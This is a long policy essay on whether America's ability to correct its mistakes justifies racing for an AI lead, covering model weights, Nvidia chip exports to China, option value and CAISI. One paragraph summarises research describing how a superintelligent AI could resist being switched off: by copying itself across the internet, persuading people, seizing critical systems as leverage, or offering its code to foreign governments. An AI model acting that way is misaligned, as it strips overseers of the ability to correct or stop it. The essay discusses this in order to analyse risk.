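Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. A later government can forbid new releases and make websites take the files down, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded. Anthropic points out that users can also remove the safeguards, and that any state or group can then use the model for cyberattacks or weapons work. It cites a test from April 2026 in which Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons far less often than American frontier models. An American lead would not by itself stop Chinese companies from publishing such models.

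A theft gives the weights to one new owner, who has every reason to keep quiet, so the victim may not find out for some time. The United States could then demand the copy back but could not check that the thief had deleted it. Normally a stolen model would soon be out of date. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes a worse case, in which China steals a model that can do AI research, uses it to build better ones, and overtakes the United States by taking fewer precautions. That would end the American lead, along with any benefit from American self-correction.

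The US government has reversed its policy on model weights. The Trump administration first declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A future administration could restore the control, but weights that had gone abroad in the meantime would stay there.

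Permanent loss of human control over an AI system is the extreme case of correction coming too late, though a permanent seizure of power by a ruler or a company would be about as hard to reverse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call it a fallacy to think that people could simply pull the plug on a superintelligent system. Switching the system off would defeat almost any goal it had, so it would have a strong incentive to prevent that. It could spread copies of itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it on, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. It could also offer its source code to foreign governments that had little to lose, a possibility the researcher Lukas Gloor raised in 2016. Rendall et al. argue that the only chance to stop it would come before it reached superintelligence.

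Nobody knows how likely it is that correction would come too late. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Temporary loss of control, however, has already happened, at OpenAI during the Hugging Face break-in.

Chip exports are easier to correct. Chips wear out and fall behind newer designs, so if a government stops the sales, the buyer's advantage will shrink over a few years. But the government will not get back the chips already sold or the models the buyer trained on them.

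### Nvidia's chips in China

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, responded by making weaker versions for China, including the H20. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell even the H20 there. Sales stopped, and Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July, during trade talks with China and after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the government said it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of the revenue from these sales.

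By then the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying the chip. Its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In August, Nvidia told some suppliers to stop work on the chip.

In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case in January 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the arrangement included a 25% tariff on the chips, which enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The department later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

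Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The Chinese government wanted its companies to rely on Chinese processors where they could. In August it let in the first H200s under its own import licences, but each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

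The obstacle was import approval, not weak demand. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people who estimated that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

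On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200-generation chips to China, but did not say why. The company had sold $2.4 billion worth under licence in the quarter to 25 October. That sum would buy only a fraction of 600,000 H200s, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong stockpile as sold or the estimate is too high.

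American policy was also changing again. Huang had resigned in November, amid allegations involving a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, saw growing agreement in Congress on limiting chip exports. At the export control bureau, by contrast, Kessler had in recent months pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

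The November rule that removed the control on weights also tightened the rules on chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. The rule also extends chip licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on to China. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

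On 3 December Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach three export control bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that they would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The H200, one generation older, would remain available case by case. Congress has not yet passed the package, which would be the first of these chip decisions made by statute.

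So the United States restricted a chip, allowed it again, permitted a much better one and then began to tighten the rules again, all in about twenty months. Each rule was easy enough to change, but changing it did not restore the previous situation. Nvidia did not get its Chinese market back when the government allowed H20 sales again in July 2025. By August 2026, in James's account, it was too late for the H200 to win that market back from Chinese-made chips. Anthropic doubts that export controls drove China to make its own chips. It notes that China's main chip programmes began years before the controls, and cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026.

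A ban would have the same limits, since it would not remove the H200s already in Chinese data centres. There seem to be fairly few of them, mostly because the Chinese government kept the rest out. If the permission of December 2025 was a mistake, that decision has so far spared the United States most of the consequences. Smuggled chips are even harder to deal with because nobody has a reliable count of them. Senators questioned Huang about smuggling on 3 December, and McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, examines what remains unanswered.

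Rented computing power is easier to take back. Under the November rule, a data centre in Malaysia that already serves Chinese companies on this scale has 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that wants to keep buying American chips has good reason to comply, but the threat is much weaker once the chips are in China.

### The value of keeping a choice open

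Economists explained in the 1970s why irreversible steps call for extra caution. In a 1974 paper on environmental preservation, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who can develop a wild area now or wait and decide later. The same year, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible actions too often. Both papers concern *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

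Suppose an action has a 0.8 probability of being benign and a 0.2 probability of being harmful. It yields +10 per period if it is benign and −30 per period if it is harmful. There are two periods, and everyone learns the truth after the first. The expected value of acting for one period without knowing the truth is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

- **Reversible action:** it is worth 2 in the first period. In the second, the planner continues only if it has proved benign, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The total is 10.
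- **Irreversible action:** it is worth 2 in each period, because the planner cannot stop even after learning that it is harmful. The total is 4.
- **Waiting:** it is worth nothing in the first period and 8 in the second, when the planner acts only if the action is benign. The total is 8.

The irreversible action has a positive average payoff, so a planner who ignored the chance to learn would take it. Waiting is worth twice as much as acting. But if the planner can stop the action later, acting at once is better than waiting, because the benefits start a period earlier. Condoleezza Rice's case for light regulation makes sense in that situation, because people can be bolder when they expect to be able to undo their mistakes.

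Many AI decisions lie in between. Suppose that an attempt to stop a harmful action succeeds with probability q. Acting at once is then worth 4 + 6q, which is more than the 8 from waiting only if q is above two-thirds. A government that rents out computing power might have that high a chance of stopping the harm, but one that allows a dangerous model's weights to be published would have a far lower chance.

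The example favors waiting in one respect, because the planner learns the truth without acting. If only the action could reveal the truth, a planner who waited would be just as ignorant in the second period, and waiting would be worth 2, less than the irreversible action. Developers learn a good deal about AI's dangers from building and using it, but they can sometimes learn without making an irreversible choice. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, it could find out what the model did in practice and still withdraw it.

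Arrow and Fisher argued that irreversibility lowers the expected benefit of an action. The planner should then weigh that lower benefit against the action's costs in the usual way, so an irreversible action can still be justified.

### How much risk builds up before a correction

A simple model relates correction time to the chance of permanent damage. Suppose a bad policy creates a constant yearly risk, r, of an irreversible disaster, and correcting the policy takes T years. The chance of a disaster within that time is 1 − exp(−rT). If r is 10% a year, the chance is 5% for a correction time of six months, 18% for two years and 33% for four. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

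The table applies the same formula to some real intervals, with a lower risk for comparison.

| Interval | Length | Chance of disaster at 2% a year | Chance of disaster at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Fable 5 to the Commerce Department's letter | 3 days | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview to the June 2026 order | About 8 weeks | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Revocation of Biden's order to the June 2026 order | 498 days | 3% | 13% |
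| One congressional election to the next | 2 years | 4% | 18% |
| One presidential election to the next | 4 years | 8% | 33% |

The 498 days (about 71 weeks) count as a correction time only if Trump's revocation of compulsory reporting was an error and the voluntary scheme of June 2026 partly corrected it. If both are true, officials acted quickly once Mythos Preview had alarmed them. But about 63 weeks had passed before anyone in power saw a reason to act, so even an instant response would have saved only about eight weeks.

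The model also applies to policies that alternate. If one party's policies carry a risk of 2% a year and the other's 10%, and the parties alternate every four years, the chance of disaster over eight years is 38%, exactly the same as at a steady 6%. Safer years cannot undo a disaster that happened in the dangerous ones. The eight-year risk would be only 15% at a steady 2%, but 55% at a steady 10%, so a country that follows the better policy half the time is still much safer than one that never does.

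Real risk will not be constant. It may be close to zero for years and then rise sharply within a few months. In that case, the average time it takes to correct a bad policy matters much less than whether a good policy is in force during those months.

### Why past recoveries may mislead

Americans can reasonably point out that their country has come through many crises. The political theorist David Runciman examines this kind of confidence in *The Confidence Trap* (2013), a history of democracies in crisis from the First World War to the financial crash of 2008. He agrees with Tocqueville that democracies adapt well and usually recover, even when their position looks hopeless. But he argues that people learn from each recovery that democracy can survive its mistakes, so they take less care to avoid new ones and put off hard choices until a crisis forces them to act.

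The record of recoveries also covers only mistakes from which recovery was possible, and this gap matters for AI. A democracy could have an excellent record of correcting such mistakes and still be helpless against one that allows no second attempt.

Rendall and colleagues draw a parallel with nuclear weapons. They argue that because nobody has fought a nuclear war, governments behave as if deterrence will work forever, although it is almost statistically certain to fail in the long run. They worry that apparent success in making AI follow human intentions could cause similar complacency. Complacency is hard to prove, since a relaxed government may be right about the risk. American officials were not wholly complacent in the spring of 2026, because they responded to what Mythos Preview could do without waiting for a disaster.

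### Forecasts that differ by decades

The reply that correction may come too late is much more pressing if very powerful AI is only a few years away. Forecasters disagree about that by decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers, assuming this happens this century, of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

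Anthropic's staff expect great advances much sooner. The company's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports that 91% of staff who answered an August survey thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Some of the difference between the staff and the institute's panel arises because making a single great discovery is easier than beating top professionals at nearly every kind of office work. That does not explain the gap between the staff and the public, who answered the same question and largely agreed on what AI could already do. The staff know more about unreleased models than most people, but people who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to work at an AI company.

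The United States will hold one presidential election before 2030 and six before 2050, so the later date would leave far more time to elect a better government and let it learn. But a middle estimate of 2050 doesn't rule out a much earlier date, and a cautious government would have to plan for that too.

Progress may also speed up after such a milestone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Congressional elections would still be two years apart, but at ten times today's pace those two years would contain as much progress as twenty years do now.

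### What the defenders answer

Defenders of the self-correction argument can say that a democracy does not have to wait for an election. The Commerce Department acted by letter against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, and at that speed hardly any risk has time to build up. But the letter worked because both models were still running under Anthropic's control. If the company had published the weights, the department could not have recalled them. Officials can also use their powers to take irreversible steps quickly, and if The Information's sources are right about the H200 approvals, Kessler was in a hurry to send chips to China.

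Aschenbrenner answers that a lead gives developers time for extra safety work. This would help most if the risk is concentrated in a few months, as he expects. The lead must also be long enough for that work. Anthropic thought in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead, well short of the 12 to 24 months it wants. Abiri doubts that leads can last, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures date from before 2026, and tighter chip controls might preserve a lead for longer.

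Rendall and colleagues question whether the United States would use the time a lead gave it well. Aschenbrenner assumes that it would treat safety as an important goal, but they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligent AI would be under control. They also argue that he takes for granted that China would not start a war to prevent an overwhelming American advantage. In Aschenbrenner's defence, a country with no lead has even less room to slow down, however much its leaders want to.

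The defenders' best answer is that a Chinese lead would not remove the danger of irreversible harm. Aschenbrenner fears a permanent dictatorship if China gets superintelligence first. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only three of China's thirteen top AI companies had published any safety test results. If the yearly risk of disaster were 10% in either country, and the United States took two years to correct an error while China took four, the risk before correction would be 18% under an American lead and 33% under a Chinese one. Correction might well come too late in both cases, but the country that corrects errors faster would still be the better choice.

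That comparison assumes that the yearly risk is the same in both countries. In the model, the result depends only on the product of the yearly risk and the correction time, so a country that corrects its errors twice as fast but runs twice the yearly risk is no safer. Rendall and colleagues think that racing for a lead raises the risk, because it takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes cooperation with China harder. They add that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence but might start if it believed that the United States was. Anthropic agrees that a close race is dangerous, but concludes that the United States should get far enough ahead that the race is no longer close. The two sides disagree partly about how China would respond to an American attempt to pull away, and knowing how quickly the United States corrects its own mistakes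 would not settle that question.

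## The reply that frequent reversals weaken oversight

A government has to notice a mistake before it can correct it, and some critics of the self-correction argument think frequent policy changes make later mistakes harder to notice, even when each change has a good reason. They say the changes drive experts out of government, lead companies to wait for rules to go away, push officials into improvising, and make other countries doubt American promises.

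Frequent reversals can also be blamed for damage that has other causes. A fair test is to imagine that the government had adopted its present policy at the start and never changed it. Any harm that would still have happened comes from something else, such as budget cuts, haste or a grudge.

### Who is left to do the testing

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, stepped down shortly after Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic, according to *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). Departures like hers are common after an election. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2021) studied the careers of millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011 and found that presidential elections increase departures among senior career officials,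 particularly in agencies whose views differ from the new president's.

Showing that such departures make a government work worse is harder, because people may also leave agencies that were already failing. Some of the best evidence comes from *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco, 2022), which compared Brazilian towns where the mayor's party had narrowly lost an election with towns where it had narrowly won. The two groups should be alike apart from the result, so later differences probably come from the change of party. New parties brought in new staff at every level, and test scores in the schools they controlled were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. Local schools outside the mayor's control showed no such effect.

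American presidents replace a far smaller share of officials than Brazilian mayors do. But CAISI is so small that it can lose much of its institutional knowledge when two or three people leave.

CAISI's worst year for leadership was 2026, even though the president did not change that year. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it, but dropped him within days. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) writes that Burns lasted four days and that many people blame his removal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account, in which the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of Burns's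 appointment.

None of these explanations involves a reversal of AI policy. If the grudge against Anthropic was the reason, a government with stable rules could have lost Burns in the same way.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. There was still no permanent director on 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

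By then the White House was taking closer control. In October a White House official said that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department (Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026)). They would report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, who run the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Some critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while other observers expect the move to give the agency more prominence and perhaps more money. The critics' worry matters more for the self-correction argument, because testers who answer to the White House may find it hard to publish bad news about a policy the president likes.

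The agency could use more money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. But reversals didn't cause this shortage. Congress provided up to $10 million to establish the agency in 2024, under Biden, and up to $10 million to expand it in January 2026, under Trump.

The June 2026 order gave the main testing job, developing the classified tests, to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend government networks and critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department has only a consultative role. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and the White House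 wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The NSA kept most of its staff, but its leadership went through what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge in 2025.

The Brennan Center's conclusion that the order depends on a weakened agency seems fair, though the center often criticizes Trump. The cuts at CISA would have done harm under any AI policy. The policy change in spring 2026 made them more harmful because it gave the agency demanding new work after many of the people who might have done it had left.

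The people who write AI policy have changed too. David Sacks left his post as the president's AI adviser in March 2026, and Sriram Krishnan, another architect of the administration's approach, was preparing to leave in June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the new team as "taking shape on the fly".

### Rules that companies expect to disappear

Companies respond to how long they think a rule will last as well as to what it requires. Suppose a company can obey a safety rule by spending $30 million on a testing team, or ignore it and pay $10 million a year in penalties. If the rule is certain to last five years, ignoring it costs $50 million, so the company hires the team. Now suppose there is a 40% chance after each year that the government withdraws the rule for good. The company would then pay penalties for an average of about 2.3 of the five years, or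 about $23 million, so ignoring the rule is cheaper than hiring the team. Ignoring it becomes the cheaper choice once the yearly chance of withdrawal passes about 26%.

Money spent on a testing team is hard to recover, so a company gains by waiting to see whether it will need one. Arrow and Fisher's work on option value follows the same logic.

American developers had good reason to think this way in 2024. The Republican platform that July promised to repeal Biden's AI order. In September the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from the largest developers, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order four months later. A company that had put off preparing for the rule would have lost nothing, though no public evidence shows how many companies waited.

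The best-known measurements of this effect come from the wider economy. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis built an index by counting articles in ten leading American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and policy (through words such as "regulation", "Congress" or "White House"), adjusting for how many articles each paper printed. Student readers checked the automated count by reading about 12,000 articles, and their results followed the index closely.

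When the index rose, companies in sectors that depend heavily on government, such as defence, health care and finance, invested and hired less, and their share prices became more volatile. Across the economy, a rise in uncertainty as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 preceded falls of about 6% in investment, 1.1% in industrial production and 0.35% in employment. Baker and colleagues warn that these economy-wide figures do not prove cause and effect, since a weak economy can itself make policy less certain.

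Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, isolated the effect of a threatened reversal more cleanly. During the 1990s Chinese exporters paid low American tariffs, but Congress could have ended that treatment in any year. China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 largely removed the threat but barely changed the tariffs themselves. Handley and Limão estimate that removing the threat explains more than a third of the growth in China's exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005, so the threat had evidently held exporters back even though Congress never acted on it.

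These findings apply to safety work only where companies do it because of a rule. Many also do it to reassure customers, avoid lawsuits or keep their own staff. Uncertainty can encourage safety work if a company fears that stricter rules are coming. OpenAI, for example, showed GPT-5.6 to officials for a month before its launch, although no rule required it to. If uncertainty delayed investment in more powerful models as well as in testing, many people who worry about AI would consider the delay a benefit. The 2026 evidence on AI rules comes mostly from journalists' interviews, which show that companies were unhappy but not whether they spent less on safety.

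Some companies respond to uncertainty about future rules by buying early. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's chips because they feared tighter American export controls. The US government did tighten the controls that October, but the expectation of this had already increased demand for the chips they were meant to restrict.

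Fear of future changes can also weaken the rules a government writes now. In May 2026, according to a Politico story cited by Fortune (2026), Sacks warned Trump that a later administration might easily make voluntary testing of new models mandatory. If the report is right, the prospect of a reversal counted against this modest measure.

The political scientist Terry Moe described this behaviour in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989). Politicians who expect to lose power one day often restrict the agencies they create so that their opponents cannot repurpose them. The agencies then work less well for everyone. Section 3(c) of the June order, which forbids reading that section as authority for compulsory licensing, fits Moe's description, although the White House may have had other reasons for including it. This harm comes from reversal itself, because it would not exist if both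 parties expected the policy to last.

### Improvised decisions

In early May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that the administration was studying an executive order to give everybody "a clear road map". Under such an order, future models would go through a process and be released after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", which needs the Food and Drug Administration's approval before it can be sold. Four weeks later Trump signed an order that did not make approval compulsory, and ten days after that the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Anthropic. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes the result as a system of case-by-case interventions "without clear rules".

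The technology industry had mostly welcomed Trump's early promises to leave it alone, but some of its members now missed Biden. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, told Politico that there was a "real need for a formal process" in place of one-off licences. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) includes his remarks and those of a policy adviser who works with major AI developers and thought the companies were "walking on eggshells". They were wary of asking the White House about its policy in case it responded by imposing export controls.

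That fear matters for oversight because American testing of new models is voluntary, so the government depends on companies to disclose what they know. In June, Amazon's researchers reported a flaw in Fable 5, and within days the model was offline around the world. A company that finds a similar flaw in its own model now has a reason to keep quiet. There is some evidence against this, since Anthropic agreed to report serious jailbreaks faster as part of the settlement that ended the controls. But it made that promise under pressure, and not all other companies have made the same one.

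Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Department on emerging technology under Biden, told Politico that officials had been dismissive of the risks for the previous year and a half, so there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". He called the resulting system "opaque, almost vibes-based" (also reported in The Next Web, 2026). Khan belonged to the administration whose policies Trump had scrapped, and he exaggerated in places. He described "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", but the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI lasted 18 and 13 days and did not cover other companies' models. CAISI had also done a good deal of preparatory work by then.

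He was right about procedure, though. When Lutnick signed his letter, the agencies had not yet built the classified tests that the June order called for. The government also had not decided who could restrict a model, what evidence they would need, or how a company could object.

Reversal was only partly to blame for the scramble in June. If Trump had kept Biden's reporting rules, officials would have received test results regularly and had some practice in judging them. But a president who had ignored the risk from the start and never changed his mind would have been just as unprepared when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The main causes were a long period of neglect and the hasty response that followed, though the decision to change the policy in 2026 was sensible.

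Improvisation also makes it easier for officials to punish companies they dislike. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute accused the administration of wanting to take down Anthropic, and said that "politically unfavored actors" should not have to pull their models on a Friday afternoon to satisfy certain officials. He added that the June order was supposed to make oversight more orderly and plainly had not (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). In February the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on the military's use of Claude. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of power. The administration's allies deny that this dispute had anything to do with the June controls. Outsiders could have checked that denial against the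 test results if there had been a published procedure with fixed criteria, but there was none.

### American promises abroad

In February 2025 the United States declined to sign the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris, which about 60 countries, including China, signed. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls. At the first of these summits, fifteen months earlier, the Biden administration had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of serious harm from frontier AI.

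The American refusal to sign the Paris statement is weak evidence that the United States breaks its promises. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, and the Paris statement was a new text that the United States had never agreed to. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, also refused to sign in Paris.

Barack Obama agreed a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, and Donald Trump left it in 2018. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz explains in *Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy* (2017) that such swings become more likely as the two parties move apart, because each president has more reason to undo the last one's work. As a result, neither allies nor adversaries can count on long-term commitments. He also argues that polarization makes it harder for the parties to agree on what went wrong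 after a failure, and so harder to learn from it. This second effect directly weakens the self-correction argument, since a country that cannot agree on its mistakes will keep reversing policy without correcting much.

Researchers have tested whether democracies keep their word, mostly by studying military alliances. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued that democracies' promises are fragile because leaders and majorities change, and the new ones may not care about their predecessors' promises. They found that democracies were less likely than other states to help their allies in war.

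Brett Ashley Leeds had found the opposite a year earlier in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), where non-democracies were more likely to violate their treaties. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), by Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel, found that non-democracies became more likely to break an alliance when a new leader drew support from different groups than the last one, but democracies did not. If that is right, a democracy's institutions can keep its commitments in place through a change of government.

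An American treaty, however, needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and leaving an alliance would itself be a political event. The government's promises on AI have had no comparable backing. Suppose an American president offered to slow down AI development if China did the same. Chinese officials would have to consider whether the next president would keep the bargain, and an executive order would give them little assurance. They might reasonably ask for more in return, or refuse. The expectation of reversal is enough to prevent a deal, so it does harm even if no president ever breaks one.

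When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, it barred customers in friendly countries along with everyone else abroad. An allied government deciding whether to run a public service on American AI now knows it could lose access overnight. The controls ended within three weeks, which spared customers most of the harm, but a hospital or tax office cannot close for that long.

Working-level cooperation between America's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute has continued through changes of government in both countries. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested the ability of Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, to carry out cyberattacks, and published their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

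### What survived the changes

The joint test points to a weakness in the critics' case. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the institute that Biden's officials had built. The institute had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Under Trump it renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

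When Mythos Preview alarmed the White House, the government already had staff who knew how to test frontier models, and companies were used to letting them. CAISI's staff later tested the safeguards on Fable 5 and did further tests on GPT-5.6, and the restrictions on both models ended soon afterwards. The voluntary review in the June order also revived the Biden-era idea of early government access to models, in a narrower form focused on cyberattacks. A reversal does much less damage when the government can resume an old policy without rebuilding the staff and working relationships it depends on.

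How well CAISI can still inform the public is in dispute. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the agency to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross, asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In August Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In November the Associated Press said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

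That last claim is too sweeping. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on another Chinese model, is dated 8 July, a month after the reported pause. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, and about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The agency has also continued to issue guidance. According to NIST, a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's performance is open for comment until February 2027.

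But both July assessments concern Chinese models. To correct American policy, the public mainly needs to know what American models can do and how well their safeguards work, so pausing reports on American models would do harm even if everything else continued. The pause seems to have followed from the June policy change, when intelligence officials gained a larger role in testing. That makes it one of the clearer cases of a defensible new policy damaging something useful in the old one.

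The agency's name has changed more often than its work. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in three years. Its mandate, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Most of the agency's knowledge lies in its staff and their methods, which a name change leaves in place. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee has backed a bill to establish the agency in law.

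Defenders of a changeable policy can add that it is harder for one interest to capture permanently. If a company persuades one president to drop a rule, the next may bring it back, and the company has to lobby again. A company also gains more from a bad rule that nobody can repeal than from one that may be gone in four years.

A policy that is easy to change is also easy to capture temporarily. A lobbyist who wants to weaken an executive order may need to persuade only the president. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers made sizable donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. It also reports that Sacks, who no longer held a White House post, was instrumental in getting Trump to hold off on the May draft. Sacks reportedly dropped his opposition once officials had shortened the review, and the whole change took twelve days.

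## The view that reversibility counts only if irreversible steps are slowed

Some people think a democracy's ability to change course counts in its favour only when a decision can be reversed, so a democracy that leads in AI has to earn trust by slowing the steps it could not take back. It might bar companies from publishing a dangerous model's weights, or from letting a model build a much stronger successor, until outsiders have tested it. Most other decisions could go ahead at full speed, because people could fix the mistakes. IFP, a Washington think tank, holds roughly this view. It advises policymakers to target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI.

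### Why a majority may bind a minority

A majority vote forces the losers to live under a rule they opposed. One common justification is that they may win a later vote and repeal it. Guggenberger and Offe (1984) made this argument in *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy"), applying it to two disputes then dividing West Germany, over nuclear power and the deployment of new American missiles. If a decision is irreversible, the losers cannot repeal it later, and a narrow majority has a much weaker claim on their obedience.

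Opponents of nuclear power who later win an election can close the reactors, but they cannot get rid of the waste. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, therefore distinguishes revisability, the legal possibility of changing a rule, from the reversibility of the rule's consequences. Andrae also considers children and later generations, who had no vote but must live with the result. He adds that politicians sometimes want irreversible results because they hope to leave a legacy.

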